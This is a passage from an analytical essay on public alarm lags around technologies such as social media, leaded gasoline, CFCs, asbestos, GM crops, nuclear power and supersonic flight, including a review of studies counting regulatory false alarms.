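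The law's early effects were modest. *Early days, early insights* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compares surveys of children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and three months later. The share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used social media, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). The law restricts accounts, and children can watch YouTube without one.

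Most children who still had an account had little need to lie about their age. Half said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm it, and 18% said the platform had guessed it wrongly. About 37% had listed themselves as 16 or over. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that Courtney Barnes and colleagues at the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months.

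Children's beliefs changed more than their use did. The share who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. These declines are encouraging if fear of missing out keeps people on these services. But most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and the share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The regulator had no comparison group of children outside the law, so other events may explain part of any change. Three months is also a very short time to judge a law whose effects may depend on children who have never had an account.

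The government announced in June 2026 that it would double the maximum fine. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that by October the regulator was preparing a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. On 3 November the High Court began to hear two challenges to the law, one from the online forum Reddit and one from a rights group that says the law limits young people's political communication (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have nevertheless moved towards similar laws.

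### The American trials

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly through the courts. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs challenge the design of the services, including autoplay and endless feeds. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July. Thousands of similar cases are pending. A second Los Angeles trial ended without a verdict when Meta and then Snap settled with the two teenagers who had sued, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

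A jury decides whether a company harmed one person, which is possible even if the average effect on teenagers is tiny. The verdict therefore adds little to the scientific dispute. Settlements add even less, but they can change the product. In August, days into the trial of a suit brought by four states, Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) note in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company admitted no wrongdoing.

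The proposed settlement sets a combined two-hour daily limit for teenagers on Instagram and Facebook, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. Meta must also block the apps at night by default and mute notifications during school hours. The settlement still needed a court's approval when the states announced it. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years (MLex, 2026), or about $1.2 billion a year, which is less than 1% of its yearly revenue of more than $200 billion.

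In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. This is probably true, though common limits would also serve Meta's interest, much as a treaty that bound foreign rivals served DuPont's. Engineers can change a feed in weeks, but a company that does it alone may lose users to its competitors.

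Privacy concerns also returned to court eight years after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about their data. A jury had found more than 43 million violations of state law. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta expects to win on appeal and that its shares were up 2% after the announcement.

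### Late for control, early for proof

| Alarm | Date | Alarm lag (lock-in 2009–2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual predators | 2006 | −6 to −3 years |
| Privacy, first alarm | 2006–2010 | −6 to +1 years |
| Elections | 2016–2017 | +4 to +8 years |
| Young people's mental health | 2017–2021 | +5 to +12 years |
| Privacy, second alarm | 2018 | +6 to +9 years |

Alarm about mental health came late for keeping social media out of childhood, but it may still have come in time for a safer design, since Meta could promise large changes to its apps in 2026. The lag is shorter than the 26 to 35 years for the second alarm over leaded gasoline, mainly because the first warning came only seven years after Facebook's launch.

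The same alarm was early relative to the evidence. When Twenge's article appeared in 2017, researchers had correlations and rising rates of depression but no large deactivation experiment and no study of the college roll-out. The most careful results since then point in the direction she feared, but the effects are much smaller than the headlines implied. Anyone who wanted good causal evidence before worrying would have had to wait until at least 2020, when about 70% of American adults were already on social media.

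The student health surveys that Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used run only to 2008, and the dates Facebook opened at each college were never secret. A researcher with both could have published much the same finding as early as 2009, when lock-in was just beginning.

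## Alarms that came before lock-in, and alarms that proved wrong

Asbestos, leaded gasoline and CFCs are famous because they spread and did harm. Technologies that early alarm stopped are much less famous, as are harmless ones that people once feared. A list of disasters therefore makes public alarm look later, and more often justified, than it is.

Suppose the public becomes alarmed early about 20 harmful technologies and late about another 20. Early alarm stops 12 of the first 20 from spreading, and late alarm stops none. A historian who studies only the harmful technologies that spread will find 8 early alarms and 20 late ones, and will conclude that alarm is late 71% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

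Studying only the warnings that proved right introduces selection bias. To guard against this, the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. Relying on volunteered examples is a weak way to search, and a later review did find some unnecessary precautions.

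### Supersonic airliners over land

In the early 1960s the US government was planning a supersonic transport, an airliner that would fly faster than sound. People on the ground hear the shock waves from such an aircraft as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. To find out whether people would put up with the noise, the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City between February and July 1964, usually eight a day. *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area* (Borsky, 1965) reports interviews with almost 3,000 residents, each questioned three times.

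| Period | Average boom (pounds per square foot) | Seriously annoyed | Could accept eight booms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 11 weeks | 1.13 | 37% | Over 90% |
| Next 8 weeks | 1.23 | 44% | 81% |
| Last 7 weeks | 1.60 | 56% | 73% |

The booms grew stronger during the test, so nobody can tell how much of the added annoyance came from louder booms and how much from months of hearing them. But nearly a third of the residents had personal or family ties to aviation, and there were no booms at night. If more than a quarter of people in such a city could not accept the booms, airlines could expect worse elsewhere. Complaints were a poor measure of this opposition because 70% of residents did not know where to complain, and fewer than 5% called the FAA.

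*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign against the supersonic airliner, describes three phases. Until 1966 the opposition was largely the work of Bo Lundberg, a Swedish aviation expert. The Harvard physicist William Shurcliff then led a citizens' league against the sonic boom, and a coalition of groups took the campaign to Congress in 1970. Congress ended funding for the airliner in March 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in 1973.

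The paper treats the booms as the key to the victory. They clearly explain the ban, but development costs had also risen sharply, and opponents had raised fears about the ozone layer and the climate. The British-French Concorde helps separate the effects of alarm from those of cost. It could fly at full speed over the sea, where the American ban did not apply, but only 14 entered airline service. Alarm kept supersonic airliners from flying fast over land, while high costs and weak demand explain most of their failure over the oceans. The ban also made those costs harder to recover, because it ruled out full-speed flights on routes such as New York to Los Angeles.

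Nobody came to depend on supersonic travel, so it has no date of lock-in and no alarm lag. The ban may now be ending. In July 2026 the FAA published a proposal to replace it with a noise limit, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) would limit the pressure from a boom to 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, less than a tenth of the average in the mildest weeks at Oklahoma City.

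### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA techniques let biologists join genes from different organisms. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists published a letter warning that bacteria might pick up antibiotic resistance or genes that cause cancer. They asked colleagues to pause certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and most cooperated.

In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and proposed a system for assessing each experiment and containing it safely. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued official guidelines based on their proposals.

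The wider public became involved only then. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* recounts that on the evening of the NIH announcement, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the research, which the city threatened to ban. A local review board met twice a week that autumn, and in February 1977 the city council allowed the work under stricter rules than NIH's, including regular laboratory inspections. At least six other American cities and towns held similar debates.

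The first drug made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982. If lock-in had not happened by then, the 1977 alarm came more than five years before it, a lag below −5 years. The alarm changed how scientists worked but not whether the technology spread. There were few laboratories, most of them needed public money, and containment let them continue their work.

The feared epidemics never came. Precautions might have prevented them at first, but NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the late 1970s and there were still no epidemics, so the early fears were probably exaggerated for most experiments. Issues in Science and Technology credits public participation with building the trust that helped make Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Companies would probably have gathered around Harvard and MIT anyway, but the rules didn't drive them away.

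### Genetically modified crops

Farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) crops quickly in the United States and hardly at all in Europe. American farmers began planting GM soybeans on a large scale in 1996, and were growing them on about two-thirds of the country's soybean land by 2001 and about nine-tenths by 2007.

The first big shipments of American GM soy reached Europe in late 1996. In March of that year the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of saying beef was safe. Campaigners and newspapers turned against GM food, and alarm was widespread by 1999. British supermarkets withdrew a GM tomato paste that had sold well for three years. The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004, and in 2015 it let member countries ban growing them. European farmers grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mainly in Spain.

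Cost can't explain this difference, because largely the same seeds were available in Europe and America, and American farmers were eager to buy them. Demand from European shoppers was weak largely because they were alarmed. Europe also had stricter rules and labels that let shoppers avoid GM ingredients, while most Americans were eating them without knowing it.

The alarm had much less effect on crops that farmers already relied on. In 2004 the American company Monsanto dropped its GM wheat before launch, after foreign buyers warned that they might stop buying American wheat. But GM soy kept spreading in the United States, and Europe kept importing large quantities of it for animal feed. Neither region has an alarm lag for GM crops as a whole, because Europe never reached lock-in and the United States never had an alarm on the European scale.

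The fear that GM food is unsafe to eat looks mistaken. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. Some worries about growing GM crops look better founded, because the Academies also found that weeds resistant to weedkillers had become a serious farming problem in places.

### Nuclear power

American orders for nuclear plants grew rapidly in the 1960s and collapsed in the mid-1970s. The collapse came before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted, though many people blame the accident for it. In September 1974 American utilities had 191 nuclear plants planned, on order or under construction, and had already delayed 57 of them by a year or more. Fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. They ordered only 11 reactors between 1975 and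 1978.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who give these figures in a chapter for the European Environment Agency, think the main causes were economic. Rising fuel prices left utilities with less money, inflation made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected. Utilities cut back on coal plants too, but they cut back more on nuclear plants because those cost more to build.

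The risk estimates of the time were too imprecise to settle the argument about safety. In 1975 an official study put the chance of an accident like Three Mile Island at between 1 in 250 and 1 in 25,000 for each year a reactor runs. With about 70 reactors, that means anywhere from one accident every four years to one every 360 years.

Alarm still mattered, partly because it raised costs. After the accident, regulators demanded changes to plants already under construction, and delays added interest to large loans. In some places alarm was decisive by itself. In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to open a finished plant at Zwentendorf. Most of the money had already been spent, so opposition to nuclear power explains the result much better than cost does. France also had large protests, but its state-owned utility kept building, and by 1990 nuclear plants supplied about three-quarters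 of the country's electricity.

The industry's early commitment to light-water reactors did not protect it from this slump. Closing working plants would have been expensive, and American reactors still supply nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, but utilities did not have to order new ones. High costs and weak demand caused most of the decline in new American orders before 1979, and public alarm made the recovery harder.

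### The search for false alarms

Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often governments regulate a risk that doesn't exist. They searched books, articles and websites for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, and first published the results in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

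A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Ordering more research did not count.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

To judge the evidence, Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, and then for journal articles. Their full list gives these totals:

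| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm but no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had ignored other risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Confirmed false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Swine flu was the most expensive of the four confirmed cases. In early 1976 a virus resembling the deadly 1918 flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but the advisory committee never properly discussed that option. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials stopped the programme because of a possible link with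 Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the artificial sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it probably does so through a process that isn't relevant to humans. Food irradiation uses radiation to kill germs and insects. American regulators withdrew their approval of its use on canned bacon in 1968 after worrying animal studies, and they approved no new uses until the 1980s. In 1971 officials had farmers plant extra corn because they expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop. The disease returned but did far less damage than they feared.

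Hansen and Tickner consider most of these decisions reasonable given the evidence at the time. That seems fair, at least for saccharin, since nobody could have known then that rats were a misleading guide to human risk.

### How the definition changes the count

A stricter definition would leave even fewer cases. Swine flu and corn blight are natural threats, and in both cases the government promoted a remedy rather than restricting a technology. Only saccharin and irradiation involved needless limits on a product or process. If the test required 95% confidence instead of 67%, saccharin might fail it too, because a few scientists still dispute the evidence.

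A looser definition could raise the count. Adding all 11 alarms that led to no regulation would bring it to 15, and also adding the 32 uncertain cases would bring it to 47, or 53% of the list. Both figures are upper limits, because the unregulated group includes the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured women, and some of the uncertain risks may turn out to be real.

The MMR case is the best argument for a looser definition, because it shows that a false alarm can do serious harm without leading to any government rule. In 1998 a small study suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Large studies found no link, and health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case fails the regulatory test. But many British parents refused the vaccine. In 2012–13 a measles outbreak around Swansea in Wales infected more than a thousand people,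 many of them children who had missed the vaccine during the scare.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers were too quick to call risks "real". He says they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, and treated statistical associations that were still disputed as proven causes. A critic writing for Cambridge Network adds that "high confidence" was the researchers' subjective judgement. Hansen and Tickner accept that others might sort the cases differently, but think the number of genuine false positives would stay small.

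The definition has another problem. Critics of precaution complain about rules for imaginary risks and about harsh rules for tiny ones. This review treats a tiny risk as real, however expensive the rule, so its count can't be used to assess the second complaint.

Four of the critics' 88 accusations held up, or 4.5%, but this figure does not measure the share of precautionary rules that were needless. Some of the accusations were very weak, such as those about global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. The list also counts some subjects more than once, with separate entries for nuclear power and Three Mile Island. Finding the share of needless rules would require a list of rules chosen without knowing how they turned out.

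The sociologist Allan Mazur came closer to a fair sample. He took 31 public alarms from 1948 to 1971 that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had described in a 1977 book, before the truth about many of them was clear. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. He counted alarms whether or not regulation followed, so his result doesn't contradict the low count for the European Environment Agency.

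Mazur also looked for signs that could have separated true warnings from false ones at the time. Warnings were more likely to be true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and if other health scares were not already in the news. Heavily promoted warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others. The size of an alarm is therefore a poor guide to whether it is justified, as the old panics about radio and comics also suggest. The two signs that did help are imperfect, since both would have counted against Rachel Carson's warning about DDT. She was a writer, not a researcher at an institution, and her warning came soon after two other well-known scares.

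### What precaution costs

*Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the precautionary principle as roughly "better safe than sorry". Critics say that delay can also be dangerous. If regulators hold back a safe technology, people lose its benefits, but nobody can identify who would have avoided food poisoning or breathed cleaner air. The policy analyst John Graham argues that caution about nuclear power left the United States more dependent on fossil fuels. This argument is stronger for places such as Austria, which refused to use a finished nuclear plant, than for the United States in the 1970s, when utilities were also cancelling plants to save money.

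Food irradiation gives a rough idea of how large such losses could be. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Over the fifteen years from 1968 to 1983, the savings would have been up to $750 million, more than three times the roughly $225 million that the swine flu programme and its lawsuits cost. The comparison is crude because it ignores price changes and assumes that shoppers would have bought irradiated chicken, which many did not want.

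Hansen and Tickner answer that a lost benefit matters less when there is another way to get it. Better hygiene on farms and in factories can also prevent food poisoning, and irradiation might have helped companies hide dirty conditions. They add that mistaken rules can lead to useful discoveries. The saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left a national system for tracking disease. They also expect regulators to catch needless rules quickly, while missed hazards can do harm for decades.

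The point about alternatives is the strongest of these, and it applied to saccharin too, since Americans could still buy it with a warning label. The discoveries are a weaker defence because the same money might have produced more if governments had spent it directly on research. Needless rules do not always disappear quickly either. The freeze on new uses of irradiation lasted about fifteen years, and the saccharin warning stayed on packets until 2000, 23 years after it first appeared.

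## What the lags have in common

Historical evidence is good enough to compare fifteen public alarms about six technologies. The table lists them roughly from earliest to latest, relative to lock-in. A dash means there is no clear date.

| Technology and alarm | Launch | First warning | Lock-in | Public alarm | First binding rule | Alarm lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars: pedestrian deaths | By 1900 | About 1900 | 1945–1956 | 1920–1923 | By 1906 | −36 to −22 |
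| Leaded gasoline, first alarm | 1923 | 1922 | 1937–1940 | 1924 | 1924 (local) | −16 to −13 |
| Cars: Los Angeles smog | By 1900 | 1950s | 1945–1956 | 1943 | By 1970 | −13 to −2 |
| Recombinant DNA | 1982 | 1974 | Not by 1982 | 1976–1977 | 1977 (local) | Below −5 |
| Social media: predators | 2004 | – | 2009–2012 | 2006 | – | −6 to −3 |
| CFCs in sprays | 1940s | 1974 | Not by 1978 | 1974–1975 | 1978 | Below −3 |
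| Social media: privacy, first alarm | 2004 | 2005 | 2009–2012 | 2006–2010 | – | −6 to +1 |
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1879 | 1898 | By about 1960 | 1964 | 1931 | About +4 or more |
| Social media: elections | 2004 | 2014 | 2009–2012 | 2016–2017 | – | +4 to +8 |
| Social media: privacy, second alarm | 2004 | 2005 | 2009–2012 | 2018 | – | +6 to +9 |
| Social media: mental health | 2004 | 2011 | 2009–2012 | 2017–2021 | 2024 (Australia) | +5 to +12 |
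| CFCs in cooling | 1931 | 1974 | 1950–1970 | 1974–1975 | 1989 | +4 to +25 |
| Cars: deaths of people inside | By 1900 | By 1959 | 1945–1956 | 1965–1966 | 1966 | +9 to +21 |
| Cars: dependence on driving | By 1900 | – | 1945–1956 | 1959–1973 | – | +3 to +28 |
| Leaded gasoline, second alarm | 1923 | 1922 | 1937–1940 | 1966–1972 | 1973 | +26 to +35 |

The asbestos lag is a lower limit. *Trends and the Economic Effect of Asbestos Bans and Decline in Asbestos* (Allen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) dates the peak of British consumption to 1960, and a country using record amounts of a material probably already depends on it.

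Six alarms came before lock-in, eight came after it, and one could be either. These counts don't show how often alarm comes late in general, because most of the cases are famous and any such list is subject to selection bias. The rows are also not all independent, since four share one lock-in date for cars and five share one for social media.

Of the eight late alarms, only those about CFCs in cooling and Facebook's possible influence on elections clearly fit Collingridge's dilemma, because in both cases the first warning came after lock-in. But qualified people warned about asbestos, leaded gasoline and online privacy before lock-in, so ignorance was not the main problem in those cases.

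Some rules came before public alarm. Britain regulated asbestos dust 33 years before the alarm of 1964, and American states limited the speed of cars well before the protests of the 1920s. These early rules did little to stop the harm. When alarm came first and a rule followed, it usually came within seven years. The exceptions were the rules on CFCs in cooling, which took 14 or 15 years, and on car exhaust, which took up to 27 because nobody knew at first that cars were causing the smog.

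### How much depends on the definitions

Some of these lags change a great deal under other reasonable definitions.

| Case | Different definition | Lag in the main table | New lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths | Lock-in of cars in 1917, when streetcar travel peaked | −36 to −22 | +3 to +6 |
| Deaths of people in cars | Lock-in of the car's design, which had not happened by 1966 | +9 to +21 | Below 0 |
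| Leaded gasoline, second alarm | Lock-in in 1950, when leaded fuel was almost universal | +26 to +35 | +16 to +22 |
| CFCs in cooling | Alarm in 1985–1988, after the discovery of the ozone hole | +4 to +25 | +15 to +38 |

Whether the pedestrian alarm counts as early or late depends most on the date chosen for lock-in. There is a case for 1917, since the decline of a rival is one of the better signs of lock-in. But that date is probably too early, because streetcars kept running for decades and cities had not yet been rebuilt around driving. Using it would also move the smog alarm to +26 years and change the count to four early alarms and ten late ones. The classification of the two leaded gasoline alarms is much more secure. No plausible lock-in date falls before 1924 or after 1966, so one alarm was early and the other late on any definition.

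The date chosen for the first warning affects the explanation for the lag but not its length. Our World in Data, a research publisher, dates the first clinical studies showing that leaded gasoline was toxic to people to 1969. If those studies count as the first warning, the evidence delay was 46 years and there was almost no alarm delay, so ignorance would explain the lag. The 1922 date is better, since doctors already knew that lead was a poison and the deaths at Bayway soon proved that the additive could kill. Still, direct evidence of harm from the exhaust came much later than the warning.

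The date of the rule is just as hard to determine. The British government accepted in 1983 that lead should come out of petrol as soon as practicable, but filling stations sold leaded petrol until 2000, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium. Drivers began to switch only in 1987, when a tax cut made unleaded petrol cheaper. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* puts the longer interval, from Henderson's warning in 1925 to the phase-out, at 50 to 70 years.

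### Are some countries simply more cautious?

Coad, Biggi and Giuliani (2021), in *Asbestos, leaded petrol, and other aberrations*, collected the years in which countries banned leaded petrol, asbestos, DDT, smoking in public places and plastic bags, and the years in which they made drivers wear seat belts. A country that was early with one of these measures was not much more likely to be early with another, which suggests that the length of a lag does not depend mostly on national institutions. National income was often a poor guide to how early a country acted, too.

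Individual countries show the same inconsistency. Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986. Yet it did not ban blue and brown asbestos until 1995, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Chronology of Asbestos Bans and Restrictions*, twelve years after Iceland had banned every kind. The United States was among the first countries to act on CFC sprays and vinyl chloride, but it did not ban its last remaining type of asbestos until 2024, 28 years after Ivory Coast banned asbestos products.

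Bans are a rough measure of how countries respond. A ban may come long after most people have stopped using a product, or long before anyone enforces it. Some of the dates are also uncertain. Our World in Data's *Global phase-out of leaded petrol in road vehicles* (2021) draws partly on a Wikipedia article and has no date for some countries. Random errors in the dates would make any real pattern look weaker, so consistent caution could be somewhat more common than the comparison suggests, though the pattern is unlikely to be strong. The politics of each hazard, including who makes the product and who would pay to replace it, seem to matter more than a general national attitude to risk.

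### Fourteen years from obscurity to peak concern

The closest thing to a regular lag comes from pollution research. Halden (2014), in *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis*, analysed more than 143,000 publications on twelve contaminants, including DDT, several solvents and microplastics. He measured concern by the number of papers published each year. He defined concern as beginning when that number rose in at least four years out of five, by an average of at least 17% a year, and as peaking in the year with the most papers.

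Concern about ten of the twelve substances had peaked, on average 14.1 years after it began, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years. Concern then took another 14.5 years to settle at a new level, but that figure is based on only three substances. Concern can also return. The number of papers on DDT peaked in 1972, the year the United States banned most uses, and again in 2008.

The regularity is less impressive than it looks. Four of the ten peaks fall between 2009 and 2012, and the data end in 2013. If research on any of those four substances later exceeded its apparent peak, the true rise took longer than Halden calculated. He also chose substances that had already attracted a lot of attention, so a contaminant that scientists ignored for fifty years could not lengthen the average.

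Scientific attention often followed better detection methods. Chemists had published on perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, since 1882, according to Halden's *Characteristics and Meta Data of Specific Contaminants of Emerging Concern* (2014). But until about 1999 they could detect it in water only at hundreds of parts per billion. Better methods lowered the detection limit to 4 and then below 1, and papers on perchlorate peaked in 2006. Similarly, scientists overlooked the antibacterial ingredient triclocarban as a pollutant for almost half a century, until a simple test appeared in 2004.

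Public alarm follows no comparable pattern. The delay between the first warning and alarm was 66 years for asbestosis, 25 for liver damage from vinyl chloride, 6 to 10 for social media and mental health, and a year at most for CFCs. Scientists respond to each other's papers and to grants that last a few years, which might make their attention more regular than that of the public, whose attention depends on newspapers, accidents and elections.

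Research does not automatically move on to new dangers, either. In the European Environment Agency's *Implications for science and governance*, environmental health researcher Philippe Grandjean took seven substances, including asbestos, benzene and PCBs, from the agency's first collection of case histories and searched for articles with their names in the title. Of the 14,816 articles published since 1899, 40% appeared in 2000–2009, long after the dangers were well known.

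That percentage alone is weak evidence, because scientists published far more papers on almost everything in those years. Grandjean's other figures are stronger. The ten most-studied environmental chemicals were all metals, with lead second. Yet a 1984 survey by the US National Research Council found that 78% of the most widely produced industrial chemicals lacked even minimal toxicity data, and later reviews found little improvement. Grandjean blames funding, institutional habits and a tradition of repeating studies until the result is beyond doubt. If he is right, alarm about one substance can lengthen the evidence delay for the next hazard by drawing researchers towards what people already fear.

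### Visible deaths and the speed of alarm

Visible deaths should frighten people sooner than statistics do. That fits the Bayway poisonings, the rare cancers among vinyl chloride workers, the children killed in city streets and the mesothelioma cases near asbestos factories.

Other deaths had no such effect. The alarm over asbestos came decades after Murray reported nine deaths from a single workroom, and the deaths of tetraethyl lead workers before Bayway caused no alarm. Tens of thousands of Americans were dying on the roads each year before the public began to blame the design of cars. CFCs, by contrast, caused alarm before anyone had identified a victim.

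So the evidence supports only a narrower claim, that deaths speed up alarm when they are sudden or unusual and clearly have one cause. Bayway, vinyl chloride and mesothelioma support this best, but they are only three cases. Car occupants' deaths were visible and common, but safety campaigns had taught people to blame bad driving.

### Substitutes and the speed of rules

CFCs provide the best evidence that substitutes speed up regulation, since binding rules came eleven years sooner for their use in sprays than in cooling. Vinyl chloride, which PVC makers could remove cheaply, also fits this pattern.

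But a substitute is not enough. Benzol and alcohol blends were on sale in the 1920s, and leaded gasoline won anyway, though both blends had real drawbacks. Asbestos is a clearer example. Dozens of countries were already doing without it by the time the United States finished banning it in 2024. Allen and colleagues compared economic growth before and after asbestos bans with growth in other countries over the same years, and found no significant effect. When Quebec's last two mines closed in 2011, employment in the surrounding regions fell by about 16,000 and recovered within two years. A small loss could easily go unnoticed in national figures, as the researchers admit, and Quebec's mines had already been shrinking for forty years. Even so, it is hard to blame the American delay on a lack of alternatives.

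Regulation can also lead companies to develop the substitute, as it did when DuPont resumed its research on refrigerants in 1986. The substitute may then cause another problem. American refiners began adding MTBE to gasoline in 1979 to replace lead, and twenty years later California banned it because it was contaminating groundwater.

The evidence therefore suggests that cheap substitutes shorten the time between alarm and an effective rule once a government wants to act. This evidence is limited to one good comparison, within CFCs, and one supporting case.

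### Concentrated industries

When an industry has only a few large companies, they can coordinate their resistance, as the makers of leaded gasoline did, but regulators also have fewer companies to deal with, which helped with CFCs.

Tobacco companies also resisted together. Their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, and they responded by paying for campaigns and research organisations that made the science look unsettled. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses this history as a warning about what happens without compulsory disclosure.

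Yet industries made up of many companies can also resist. The "motordom" of the 1920s included thousands of dealers and local motoring clubs, and it changed the law on who could use the street. A concentrated industry can also change its position. General Motors helped introduce leaded gasoline in 1923 and helped end it in 1970, when it needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters. Its interests had changed far more than the number of its competitors. The European Environment Agency cautions that blaming companies in hindsight overlooks the mixed and even contradictory motives behind their decisions.

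Delay may also have causes other than industry. Schwartz (2022), in *Too Little Too Late*, blames scientific uncertainty for the slow and incomplete American regulation of asbestos, the insecticide chlorpyrifos and PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Rothschild (2024) blames the way American law requires the EPA to justify its rules, and argues that Congress left the underlying problems in place when it amended the law in 2016. Rothschild's explanation is better for asbestos after 1989, because a court stopped the ban even though scientists had agreed for decades that asbestos killed people. Uncertainty is a more convincing explanation for PFAS, which include more than 9,000 chemicals.

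Leaded gasoline and CFCs were two of the most concentrated industries, but they ended up on opposite sides, so industry concentration does not work as a general explanation. What the leading companies stood to lose explains their behaviour better.

### Do early alarms fade?

Of the six early alarms in the table, at least four faded. Newspapers lost interest in leaded gasoline after 1925, in drivers' responsibility for pedestrian deaths later in the 1920s, in recombinant DNA once laboratories had rules, and in CFCs once the United States had banned sprays containing them. Los Angeles residents, however, kept complaining about smog for decades.

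But late alarms fade too. Public attention to climate change fell sharply after 2007, when cars had already been locked in for half a century. So alarms often fade, as Downs said, but early ones don't seem more likely to fade than late ones.

Winning a rule or an institution before people lose interest matters more. The American ban on supersonic flight over land has outlasted the alarm over sonic booms by decades, and the Montreal Protocol's institutions later helped governments limit HFCs. European resistance to GM crops also produced lasting rules. The leaded gasoline alarm of 1924, by contrast, left no lasting rule or agency, and use of the fuel spread. Four or five cases fit this pattern, making it the best supported. But even a lasting rule can fail. Speed limits outlived the anger of the 1920s, yet cities still gave the streets to cars.

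### Whether lags are getting shorter

Alarm about social media came much sooner after launch than alarm about older products.

| Case | Years from launch to lock-in | Years from launch to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cars: deaths of people inside | At least 45–56 | At least 65–66 |
| CFCs in cooling | 19–39 | 43–44 |
| Leaded gasoline, second alarm | 14–17 | 43–49 |
| Social media: mental health | 5–8 | 13–17 |

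The alarm lag is shorter for social media too, but this comparison is weak because it rests on one young technology. By 2026 the longest possible lag for social media was 17 years, so a delay as long as the one for leaded gasoline would not have shown up yet. Lock-in also came faster, and reacting in fifteen years instead of forty-five doesn't help if the technology is hard to reverse after eight.

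There is better evidence that countries abandon a known hazard faster than they used to. Allen and colleagues studied 49 countries that had used large amounts of asbestos and measured how long each took to cut consumption to a quarter of its peak. Britain's consumption peaked in 1960 and took 25 years to fall that far. Hungary's peaked in 1980 and took 14 years, and Chile's peaked in 1995 and took four. Countries still using a lot of asbestos would distort a simple average, so they estimated the chance that a country reaches the one-quarter mark in any given year. That chance was about 4.1% higher for each year later that a country's consumption peaked.

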